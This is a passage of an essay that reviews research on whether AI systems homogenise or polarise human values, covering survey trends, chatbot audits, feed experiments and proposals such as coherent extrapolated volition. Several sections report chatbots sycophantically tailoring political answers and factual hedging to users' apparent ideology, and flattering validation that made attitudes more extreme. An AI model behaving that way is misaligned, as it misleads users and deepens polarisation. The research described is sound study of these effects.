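Researchers divide a trend into the part caused by generational replacement, as older people die and younger people take their place, and the part caused by change within each generation. Suppose a population is half old and half young, and 60% of the old but 20% of the young support a law. Overall support is 40%. Twenty years later, the older generation is a quarter of the population, and support has fallen by 10 points in each generation, to 50% and 10%. Overall support is now 20%. Half of the 20-point fall came from replacement and half from people changing their minds.

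The share of change due to generational replacement varies greatly between issues. The Economist's *Talkin' 'bout my generation* (2019) reports that 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries in 1972, compared with about a quarter in 2019. Views within each generation had hardly changed, so replacement explained the whole decline. Kiley and Vaisey likewise attribute recent growth in support for legal marijuana mainly to replacement.

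Cohort replacement also seems to matter more for subjects that people find hard to discuss. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) bases this finding on 56 questions in eight countries. This may be because adults rarely hear each other's arguments about such subjects.

Generational replacement changes national averages slowly. Suppose 40% of today's adults hold a view, 80% of everyone who comes of age from now on will hold it, and nobody ever changes their mind. If adult life lasts 60 years, support reaches only 53% after 20 years and takes 60 years to reach 80%. An AI system that influenced mainly teenagers could therefore have a large eventual effect but barely change national averages at first.

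Kratz (2025) found that Germans with different levels of education grew further apart in their concerns about immigration, both as they aged and from one generation to the next. Events can add to differences between generations. In *Generational Imprints*, Keskintürk (2025) found that white Americans' attitudes to the police changed more among the young around the time of George Floyd's killing and the protests that followed.

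### Moral views that spread and one that retreated

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey note that three decades later, this view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

Acceptance of gay rights spread differently, because many adults changed their minds. Answers to all six questions about gay rights in Kiley and Vaisey's study showed lasting change, during a period when leading Democrats, including President Obama, and some Republicans endorsed gay marriage. Kiley and Vaisey think these leaders influenced the public, though politicians may also have followed voters. Internationally, however, countries moved apart most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, so a moral view that spreads rapidly within some countries can increase the differences between countries.

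In 1919, after decades of campaigns that presented alcohol as a moral evil, the United States amended its constitution to ban making and selling it. A second amendment ended Prohibition in 1933. Each amendment needed the approval of three quarters of the states, so even a change with broad political support can be reversed. Representative opinion surveys didn't yet exist, so we can't tell how many people had changed their moral view of drinking and how many had simply decided that the ban didn't work.

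### Which models fit this history

For adults, the evidence favours models in which people keep returning to an anchor opinion over models in which they adopt each new compromise as their own view. The change in views on gay rights is an exception. If Kiley and Vaisey are right about what caused it, that change resembles the effect of a single source reaching many people at once.

A model in which people simply average their views with those of others does not fit the differences between countries well, because growing contact should have brought countries together. The model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which groups live under different conditions, fits better. Contact within a region could then make neighbours more alike while different conditions kept regions apart. Models in which people reject distant views could also fit, since Jackson and Medvedev suggest that some non-Western countries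 may have reaffirmed traditional values to distinguish themselves from the West. The survey data can't show which explanation is right because they include people's answers but not who influenced them.

### Translation, new data and the missing endpoint

Comparisons between countries also depend on translation. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) notes that organizers adapt every question in the World Values Survey to local languages. If the word for "justifiable" means "morally right" in one language and "excusable" in another, two countries with the same values could give different answers. This would matter less for trends if the difference stayed constant, but a word's meaning can change over forty years. Jackson and Medvedev add that the 40 questions don't cover all values, and that the samples may miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples.

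diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* presents results from Greece in 2025. To look for AI's influence in such data, researchers would first have to subtract the trend from before 2022.

Even a perfect record of the past 40 years would not show where values are heading. Suppose acceptance of some practice rises steadily from 10% to 90% over 40 years in one country, and begins the same rise 20 years later in another. The gap between them grows to 40 points in the first 20 years, stays there for the next 20 and closes in the 20 after that. Surveys from the first 40 years would show divergence followed by a plateau, much as Jackson and Medvedev found. But those surveys would look the same if acceptance in the second country then stopped at 50% and the gap never closed.

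## Measurements of AI systems in public use

Researchers can look for AI's influence more directly by testing the chatbots and feeds that people use. In the models, an AI could draw all its users towards one position or repeat each user's own view back to them. Audits of deployed chatbots have found signs of both.

AI can also make a society's texts or sources more alike without making its values more alike. Suppose a thousand people, evenly divided on euthanasia, ask a chatbot to polish their letters to their member of parliament about it. The letters may end up in much the same style while the senders remain evenly divided. If they ask for the main arguments instead, they may all read the same five and still weigh them differently. Society moves closer to a consensus on values only if people change what they consider important, and few studies of deployed AI measure that.

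### A pull towards the centre

In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested whether popular chatbots moderate their users' politics. According to his article, which beSpacific quotes at length in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok drew users towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) suggests that one reason for this moderation is that the developers' most important customers are businesses, such as banks and law firms, that need accurate answers.

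Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that Burn-Murdoch started from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. James Rosen-Birch describes the rest of the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Language models, rather than real people, played the users and discussed political subjects with each chatbot. Half of these simulated users had beliefs based on the survey data. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion by giving 80% weight to the user's first opinion and 20% to the chatbot's answer.

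This is the averaging rule with a β of 0.2, so part of the result follows from the arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user at 0.1 who hears an answer of 0.4 moves to 0.16. Under this rule, any answer between the user's view and the centre makes the user more moderate. The test therefore measured where the chatbots' answers lie, but how far people move toward them was an assumption.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure comes from a study of chatbots instructed to persuade people, so it can't be assumed to apply to ordinary chats. Experiments on people give this objection mixed support. An ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap in the decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, but GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly change how extreme people's views on gun control were. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems too harsh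 because the article reports that hardliners moved towards the centre, on average, even when the chatbot knew their leanings.

The differences between the systems' centres matter as much as their moderation. As in the model with two rival AIs, users who start far apart may come closer without ever agreeing, while those who agree at first may move apart.

The centres may be further apart for models from different countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that developers can build in an ideology, deliberately or not, through the training data they choose and how they later adjust a model. PsyPost describes an analysis in which Western models portrayed people associated with human rights and inclusivity more positively, while Chinese models favoured people associated with state stability and economic control. DeepSeek's similarity to GPT on American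 policy questions therefore doesn't show that Chinese and American models agree on the issues that divide the two countries.

USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarizes a review which concludes that AI systems tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. Since 1981, countries' views have diverged on related questions, such as whether children should learn obedience. If people everywhere used the same Western chatbots, the chatbots' influence would work against this divergence, but national chatbots could increase it.

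### Answers that follow the user

*LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a chatbot's political answers depend on the user's described politics. The researchers asked 21 models how strongly they agreed with each statement in 56 opposing pairs about Brazilian politics, on subjects such as welfare, security and the environment. The instructions described the user as left-wing or right-wing, or gave no description. The researchers scored the answers from −4 (full support for the left-wing statements and full rejection of the right-wing ones) to 4 (the reverse).

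Without a description of the user, every model except a version of Grok scored below 0, some only slightly. When the researchers described the user, all 21 models moved towards the user's side, and most of those that had leaned left gave right-leaning answers to a right-wing user. The models differed more in how far they moved than in where they started. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano moved furthest, while Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 moved least. A model's size did not predict how far it moved.

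Most models' answers shifted more for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. Soares and colleagues caution that the statements could explain this, if the wording of the right-wing ones made models less likely to endorse them. Answers changed most on the economy and security, and least on corruption, justice and democratic institutions, where developers may have set stricter limits. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, advises users to ask explicitly for arguments on both sides (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*).

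A chatbot may be able to infer people's politics even when they don't state them. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American voter, from the far left to the populist right, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated voters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, but never stated their ideology. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They accommodated confrontational users the most, although those users almost never conceded anything.

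After each conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT factual questions. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, it gave a clear no to more than 85% of the liberal and centrist users, but to only about 60–70% of the most conservative ones. When it didn't give a clear no, it often mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Its answers about the cause of global warming and the safety of vaccines hardly varied. A chatbot may therefore adapt its answers most when it can hedge without saying anything false, which would make its answers to questions of value especially likely to vary with the user.

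The chatbots also tailored book recommendations to users' politics. Grok recommended books by conservative authors to the most conservative users more than 90% of the time, and to the most liberal users less than 4% of the time. If people follow such recommendations, the chatbot influences whose views they read after the conversation ends.

Bisbee and colleagues think their results are probably an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording from −1 to 1, based on whether it used terms such as "undocumented worker" or "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 higher on average. This shows that some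 adaptation also happens in real conversations, though a chatbot can repeat a person's terms to stay on topic without agreeing with them.

Fortune (2025) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that also found that steering could change chatbots' answers about elections. Sarah Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that chatbots could start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. That might help users who ask a single question. In longer conversations, it may only delay the tailoring of answers to the user, since ChatGPT and Grok adapted to users during arguments.

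### When a chatbot moderates and echoes at once

A chatbot can move its answer towards a user and still be more moderate than that user, so these audits need not contradict Burn-Murdoch's result. The table shows examples calculated for two hypothetical people who stand at 0.1 and 0.9 and give the chatbot's answer a weight of 0.2.

| Answers to the two users | Users' new views | Gap, originally 0.8 |
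|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to both | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.84 |

Suppose a share τ of the chatbot's answer comes from the user's own view, as in Michaud and Jansson's model, and the rest comes from the chatbot's default position. A user who moves a fraction β of the way towards the answer then moves β(1 − τ) of the way towards the default. Tailoring therefore weakens the pull towards a shared default, but if users average their views with the answers, it drives them apart only if the answers are more extreme than their own views.

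The Brazilian audit can't show which row of the table is closest to reality, because it measured how far the answers moved but described users only as left-wing or right-wing, without placing them on the same scale. Burn-Murdoch's simulated users did have positions, and the result for hardliners fits the second row. The main uncertainty is whether people average their own views with the chatbot's answers at all. Someone who treats a sympathetic answer as confirmation may become more extreme even if the answer is milder than their own view. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots instructed to validate people did make their attitudes more extreme.

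### How varied the answers are

A chatbot could also narrow a society's range of ideas without favouring any side, by telling everyone the same things. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 27 models released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers used 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, racism and K-pop. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims, and they grouped the claims that had the same meaning.

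Their measure comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species. If pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i, diversity is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally common claims have a diversity of 4. If one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, diversity is about 1.2, because a reader would nearly always see the same claim.

Diversity scores rose over time in most model families, with especially large gains for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Yet every model scored below a comparison set made from the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, or about 16% less. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 18.7% is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger than measured,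 because the study's sampling method tended to understate the diversity of search.

Giving a model web pages to draw on raised the diversity of its output by about 70% on average. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) likewise finds that leading models often reduce many valid answers to a few standard ones. This finding describes how narrow the answers are now, and they could have been narrower before.

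The range of answers also depended on the country. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers on national topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any of them. People who rely on such answers may learn their own country's history as English speakers see it.

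Nobody reads 40 web pages on every topic, however, and variety across a population differs from variety for each person. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same four arguments about euthanasia, while people who search the web each read one page with a single argument, and those pages contain eight different arguments in total. Each chatbot user knows more arguments than each searcher, but the searchers as a group know twice as many as the chatbot users. The chatbot could therefore make individuals better informed while leaving society with fewer ideas to pass on. The measure also counts false claims as diversity, and it doesn't record what readers believe afterwards.

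### Writing that sounds alike

The evidence for less varied text is stronger. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts by people. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. In 87% of cases, the original and the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning.

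AI rewriting can therefore remove much of a text's style while preserving its message. But a high similarity score can hide a small change of stance, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found consistent shifts in stance in posts edited by AI. Rewriting also makes an author's values harder to infer from the text. It weakened the link between words about friends and concern for loyalty, although the link between religious words and concern for purity remained. Researchers who infer a society's values from its online writing could therefore mistake a change in editing for a change in values.

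AI can also make the content of writing more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2025) gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model. Readers judged these stories more creative and enjoyable, particularly when the writers were otherwise less creative. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, but the stories written with it resembled one another more.

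*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such effects outlast the use of AI. In a seven-day laboratory experiment, some of 61 students used ChatGPT for creative tasks, and the researchers tested them again 30 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity once they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. In terms of the models, the gain in creativity resembled a temporary change in a person's current view, while the lasting similarity resembled a change in their anchor. The sample was small, and remembering a chatbot's ideas for a month is very different from adopting its values.

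### What people wrote after a new release

Qiu and colleagues looked for a narrowing of people's own ideas by analysing only what users wrote to ChatGPT. They used about 838,000 WildChat conversations from a 12-month period, removing those that seemed to come from automated applications. A language model extracted the concepts in the messages, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with broad subjects dividing into more specific ones. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity is higher the farther apart two concepts picked at random from the messages usually lie in the tree.

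The diversity of these value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested for a kink, a sudden change in the slope of the trend, when the site switched to a new version of a GPT model. Three switches had enough data for this comparison. For example, diversity might fall by 0.01 a month before a switch and by 0.03 a month after it. Most other influences change gradually, so a kink on the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

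On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches. Qiu and colleagues suggest that each version was trained on more recent human text and repeated popular ideas back to its users. But the results for the last GPT-3.5 switch were weak or mixed on other measures. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether the drops just reflected a change in who was using the site. For these users, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

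A new version could also change people's messages without having learned anything from them. It might be better at some tasks, so people bring it more of those, or its replies might prompt different follow-up questions. Some people may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, and the GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred.

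Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection, but Bisbee and colleagues argue that the site attracted people who wanted to experiment with an unrestricted chatbot. They found that many repeat users switched between conservative and liberal wording from one chat to the next, so the messages are weak evidence of what users believe.

Even if the diversity of concepts did fall, values may not have converged. Two people with strong, opposite views on abortion use closely related concepts when they write about it. If they used to write about religion, taxes and the environment as well, and now write only about abortion, diversity would fall while they disagreed as much as before. The chat logs are evidence that people may be writing about a narrower range of subjects, but only weak evidence about their values.

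### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers who study feeds have also measured people's attitudes, with mixed results. Qiu and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which recommendation systems created echo chambers, studies with opposing findings, and reviews that reached no definite conclusion. The Facebook and Instagram experiments around the 2020 election did not make people's attitudes less polarized.

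*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower change on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, then moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The result concerns dislike between parties rather than the distance between their positions, but it shows that the order of posts alone can affect how people feel about their opponents.

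In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Party identification and dislike between parties did not change significantly.

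Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. It had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. In the models' terms, the feed had changed the influence matrix, so removing the AI did not restore the earlier conditions. Two people with the same type of feed today could therefore see different views because they had different types in the past. Seven weeks is too short to show whether the shift in opinion would last, and opinions about a war or an investigation can change while underlying values stay the same.

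Qiu and colleagues propose using a browser extension in the same way to alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. They add that AI companies could run larger and longer experiments on their own systems. To show whether values converge, experimenters would have to ask the same people over several years what matters to them, and include the friends and relatives they influence.

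## Whether keeping the process of value change fixes where it ends

Some proposals for advanced AI would rely on people's capacity to reflect on their values instead of building today's values into the AI. They assume either that reflection leads to particular values or that whatever values it leads to will be acceptable.

### Proposals that rely on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B, so his "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky wants a very capable AI to apply this reasoning to all of humanity by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed together.

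These wishes may conflict, so under the essay's proposal the AI acts only on those that many people share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing an outcome takes less agreement than bringing about a specific one. Where the predictions diverge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for people to decide. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it shuts down safely. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky moves the rules about agreement out of the core of the proposal because he fears they would make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

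So the proposal needs some overlap between people's wishes, but not full convergence. The essay *CEV*, named after the proposal, argues that the overlap shrinks the further we extrapolate, and that we should combine people's wishes before extrapolating them. Suppose three people's views are at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and long reflection takes any view below 0.5 to 0 and any view above it to 1. Extrapolating first leaves them disagreeing, at 0, 0 and 1. Averaging first gives 0.43, and reflection then takes the whole group to 0, including the person who would have ended at 1.

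In a "long reflection", people would do the thinking themselves. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then deliberate about what to do with the universe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe this idea briefly in *AGI and Lock-in*, citing Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

Kanwal and Tran would instead regulate AI's influence while people's preferences develop. They propose five constraints:

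- The AI should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- The person should still endorse the course of events when looking back on it.
- The AI should not shift the person's preferences too far.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

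None of these says where a person's values should end up.

### Why reflection might lead to agreement

People share many needs and emotions, so reflection may lead them to similar concerns. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could settle their disagreement. And if there are moral truths, careful inquiry might find them.

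Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines these hopes in detail. It assumes that the best futures are a narrow target, so that even small errors about what is valuable would lose most of the achievable value. It then asks whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Present agreement is weak evidence. People agree on health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences will want very different lives.
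2. Past moral progress is also weak evidence. Liberal values may have spread through historical accident, because they suited industrial economies, or because trade and the fear of war rewarded conformity. These causes may not persist.
3. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors of logic, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, or reject conclusions that seem alien to them.
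4. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning it.
5. If there are no moral truths, nothing draws different people to exactly the same view. Even two people who both want to maximize happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain most of it. They could also differ in how they reflect, for example in how much they trust their first intuitions.
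6. Convergence on the correct view is therefore unlikely either way.

Forethought also considers whether wealth would make people more altruistic, since they eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

The second step relies on the premise that moral views have broadly been converging on liberal democratic values. The World Values Survey gives this limited support because countries' values grew further apart on many questions, which makes the case for convergence even weaker.

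However, Forethought's standard is much stricter than consensus in the earlier models. People could agree closely enough to share laws and institutions and still miss a very narrow target. Someone who doubts the target is that narrow can accept most of the argument's steps and still expect useful agreement.

Forethought compares reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. After 10 metres, people who set off in different directions are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. How far apart they end up depends on whether anything pulls them back. If each walker takes 10,000 random steps left or right, they will typically end up about 100 steps from the start. If they also return 2% of the way to the start after each step, the typical distance levels off at about 5 steps. Shared human nature could provide such a pull, but Forethought doubts that it is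 precise enough to bring people to the same narrow target.

### When the order of arguments matters

Even one person's values might not have a single endpoint. Yudkowsky accepts that if Fred's life could unfold in several ways, the different Freds would probably design different AIs.

Suppose someone's view is at 0.5. They take an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 0.3 of their view, and then they move halfway towards that conclusion. One argument supports 0.2 and another supports 0.8. If they hear the argument for 0.2 first, they move to 0.35, and 0.8 is now too far away to consider. As they keep hearing both arguments, they end up at 0.2. Hearing them in the opposite order would take the person to 0.8.

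In this case, further reflection deepens the difference, because each time the person returns to the argument they accepted, they move further from the other one. An AI tutor that chose the order of the arguments would also choose where the person's values end up, even if it presented both arguments accurately and equally often.

### What Brouwer's theorem guarantees

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer can show that a process of value change would leave some set of values unchanged, but not that a society will reach those values. Suppose we describe a society's values by a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each person and priority. The set of all such lists is closed (it includes its boundary), bounded and convex (any weighted average of two lists is also in the set). Brouwer's theorem says that any continuous rule that turns every list in the set into a list in the set leaves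 at least one list unchanged.

The case of one number shows why. The rule cannot move 0 lower or 1 higher. If its output is above its input at 0 and below it at 1, the two must be equal somewhere in between.

The theorem guarantees at least one resting state, but there may be several, they may not be stable, and the process may never reach one. Four simple rules for the next value of x show how these cases differ.

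| Next value | Resting states | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| x | Every value | The society stays wherever it starts |
| 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | A start at 0.49 leads to 0, and a start at 0.51 leads to 1 |
| 1 − x | Only 0.5 | A start at 0.2 leads to 0.8, then 0.2, and so on forever |
| 0.5x + 0.2 | Only 0.4 | Every start leads to 0.4 |

The second rule describes a large population in which everyone adopts the majority view among three people chosen at random. The last rule has a unique, stable endpoint because it halves the distance between any two starting values. To show that a society has such an endpoint, we would need evidence that its rule shrinks differences in this way, not just that the rule is continuous. The Friedkin–Johnsen model shrinks differences when everyone is partly stubborn and their anchors stay fixed.

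A resting state also need not be a consensus, since two camps whose values have stopped changing are at rest too. The theorem requires the rule for how people influence one another to stay fixed. If new technology keeps changing that rule, a state that is at rest under the current rule may not be at rest under a later one.

Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of what people "would want" might lead to different final definitions, each best by its own standard. He accepts any of them as long as the result is a good place to live, so the designers' first choices could permanently affect the outcome.

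### Whether reason requires averaging

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued that rational people should reach consensus by averaging their views. Suppose Ann and Ben have heard each other's reasons and still disagree. If Ann respects Ben's judgement but keeps her view unchanged, she treats his judgement as worthless, which contradicts her respect for it. She should therefore move to a weighted average of their views. The same reasoning applies to the new views, so people should keep averaging. If respect connects everyone in the group, they end up agreeing. This argument turns the French–DeGroot model from a description of how people behave into a claim about how they ought to behave.

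*Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) concludes that such models have trouble with disputes about unknown facts but are promising for non-factual ones. One difficulty with factual disputes is that averaging can imply a connection between events that nobody believes are connected. Suppose Ann and Carla agree that two events are unrelated. Ann gives each event a 20% chance, and therefore a 4% chance that both happen. Carla gives each an 80% chance, and therefore a 64% chance that both happen. Their averages are 50% for each event and 34% for both, but if the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%.

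The main objection, which *Rational Consensual Procedure* makes in defence of Habermas, is that averaging cannot substitute for argument. Habermas held that people should reach agreement by giving reasons. If averaging replaces part of the discussion, people lose information they could have used. If they still disagree after a complete discussion, nothing shows that averaging is more rational than leaving the question open until they learn more.

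In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre add a practical objection. They propose a minimal condition for treating someone as at least as competent as oneself, and show that averaging cannot meet it.

Repeated averaging is particularly hard to justify. Ann already took Ben's judgement into account in the first round, so if she has learned nothing since, it is unclear why she should move again. Respect also works differently for values, because a religious believer can admire an atheist's judgement without having a reason to become a little less religious.

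Repeated averaging with an AI that never changes its view brings everyone to the AI's position. Lehrer and Wagner's reasoning therefore has the odd consequence that resisting such an AI would be irrational, even if it had offered no new argument.

### What it could mean to preserve the process

Keeping the way people influence one another the same does not guarantee the same outcome. In a model where people repeatedly average their values with those of others, a single nudge permanently shifts the consensus. An AI that influenced people for a year and then disappeared could therefore change where their values end up, even if people went on influencing one another as before.

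It is also unclear what the process includes. AI can change whom people listen to, what messages they receive and which anchors they return to. At least three policies are possible.

One way to keep the process of value change is to freeze influence as it was before chatbots. But platforms were already using AI to choose what people read, and children born since chatbots arrived have no earlier pattern of influence to restore. Even if the influence matrix were frozen, a writing assistant could still alter people's messages. Freezing the anchors, which are people's fixed reference points, would come close to fixing the values themselves.

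Another is to limit AI's effect, as Kanwal and Tran propose. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences with those they would have had under a chosen baseline. If D(t) is the difference at time t, the rule is

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B, and D(t) ≤ δ at every step.

B limits the AI's total influence over the period, and δ limits how much the AI may change the person's expected preferences at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a speed limit, but as written it limits distance. This is an advantage, because a speed limit alone would let an AI move someone's preferences any distance in small enough steps.

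However, an AI can satisfy this rule and still be certain to make a person extreme. Suppose the person would have stayed at 0.5 without the AI, and the AI moves them to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their expected position is still 0.5, so the rule is satisfied. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes with and without the AI would fix this.

The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in others, and they accept that the choice is a moral one. A baseline without intervention could protect addiction or discrimination. They leave groups of users for future work. But values spread between people, so the right comparison may be with a whole society without the AI, which nobody can observe.

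The third policy is to let people choose their AI. This respects their judgement, but one person's choice can affect everyone else. The table applies the three policies to Ann, Ben and Carla, who start at 0, 0.4 and 1 and average as before. Anyone who uses an AI gives it a weight of 0.05.

| Policy | AI in use | Where the three end |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze influence | None | All at 0.45 |
| Limit its effect to 0.05 | One fixed at 0.8, used by all | All at 0.50 or below |
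| Free choice | One fixed at 1, used only by Carla | All at 1 |
| Free choice | One fixed at 0 for Ann and one fixed at 1 for Carla | 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 |

In the third row, Ann and Ben give way to Carla's AI, as they did to her unchanging text, but they take more than 50 rounds to move halfway. Earlier influence can also shape what people choose, as with the X users who kept following accounts that the site's algorithm had led them to.

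Asking people afterwards whether they approve would not solve this, because an AI that changes someone's values may also change the standard by which they judge the change. Kanwal and Tran therefore need their limit on influence as well as their requirement that people endorse the result.

As another safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI not argue with people about morality or show them its predictions. If people could look up what they would eventually conclude, they might stop working it out, and the AI would have no independent reasoning left to predict.

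### Living together without agreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that AI should aim for convergence. They call the assumption that rational people would agree under ideal conditions the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They consider it optional, much as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still get a consistent geometry.

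Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Someone may obey a ruling they dislike because they consider the court legitimate, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it. To fit AI into such arrangements, Leibo and colleagues propose that systems should know the context they work in, communities should shape the rules of the AI they use, these rules should keep adapting, and authority should be spread across many overlapping bodies.

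As evidence, they point to disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. That is a good reason not to expect real societies to agree soon, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen under ideal conditions, which no society has experienced. They also treat coherent extrapolated volition as a search for one underlying truth, although Yudkowsky considers a single grand moral theory unlikely.

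Coexistence needs some agreement too. Leibo and colleagues accept that it often relies on widely held rules of procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. Letting communities shape their own AI could also keep groups apart that would otherwise have agreed, as in the example with two rival AIs. Leibo and colleagues might accept that gap as a consequence of letting communities differ, but the policy would have partly caused it.

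Bargaining is another alternative to agreement, and Forethought considers it the most likely route to a very good future. If most people wanted a familiar kind of utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Groups can also share resources. Suppose people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom each control half of everything. If they use their halves separately, each group gets 50% of what it wants. If a society that is both happy and wise would give each group 90%, both should prefer that society.

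Similar values do not always make bargaining easier. Two groups that both prize worship but believe in different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with environmentalists. Forethought also warns that groups could extract concessions by threatening to create what others most hate. Bargaining works badly if few people hold power, because a good moral view may then have nobody to represent it. It also works badly if a majority can ban what a minority values. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the paper, once expected the future to achieve less than 1% of its potential value if humanity survived. He raised his estimate to 5–10% because of these arguments about convergence and trade.

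### How an open process could end

Both bargaining and reflection can stop for good if an institution gains the power to fix the outcome. Qiu and colleagues' theorem concerns populations that become too sure of a belief to revise it. Finnveden and colleagues examine institutions that could hold on to a goal even if the people living under them changed their minds. They argue that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person would make such institutions possible:

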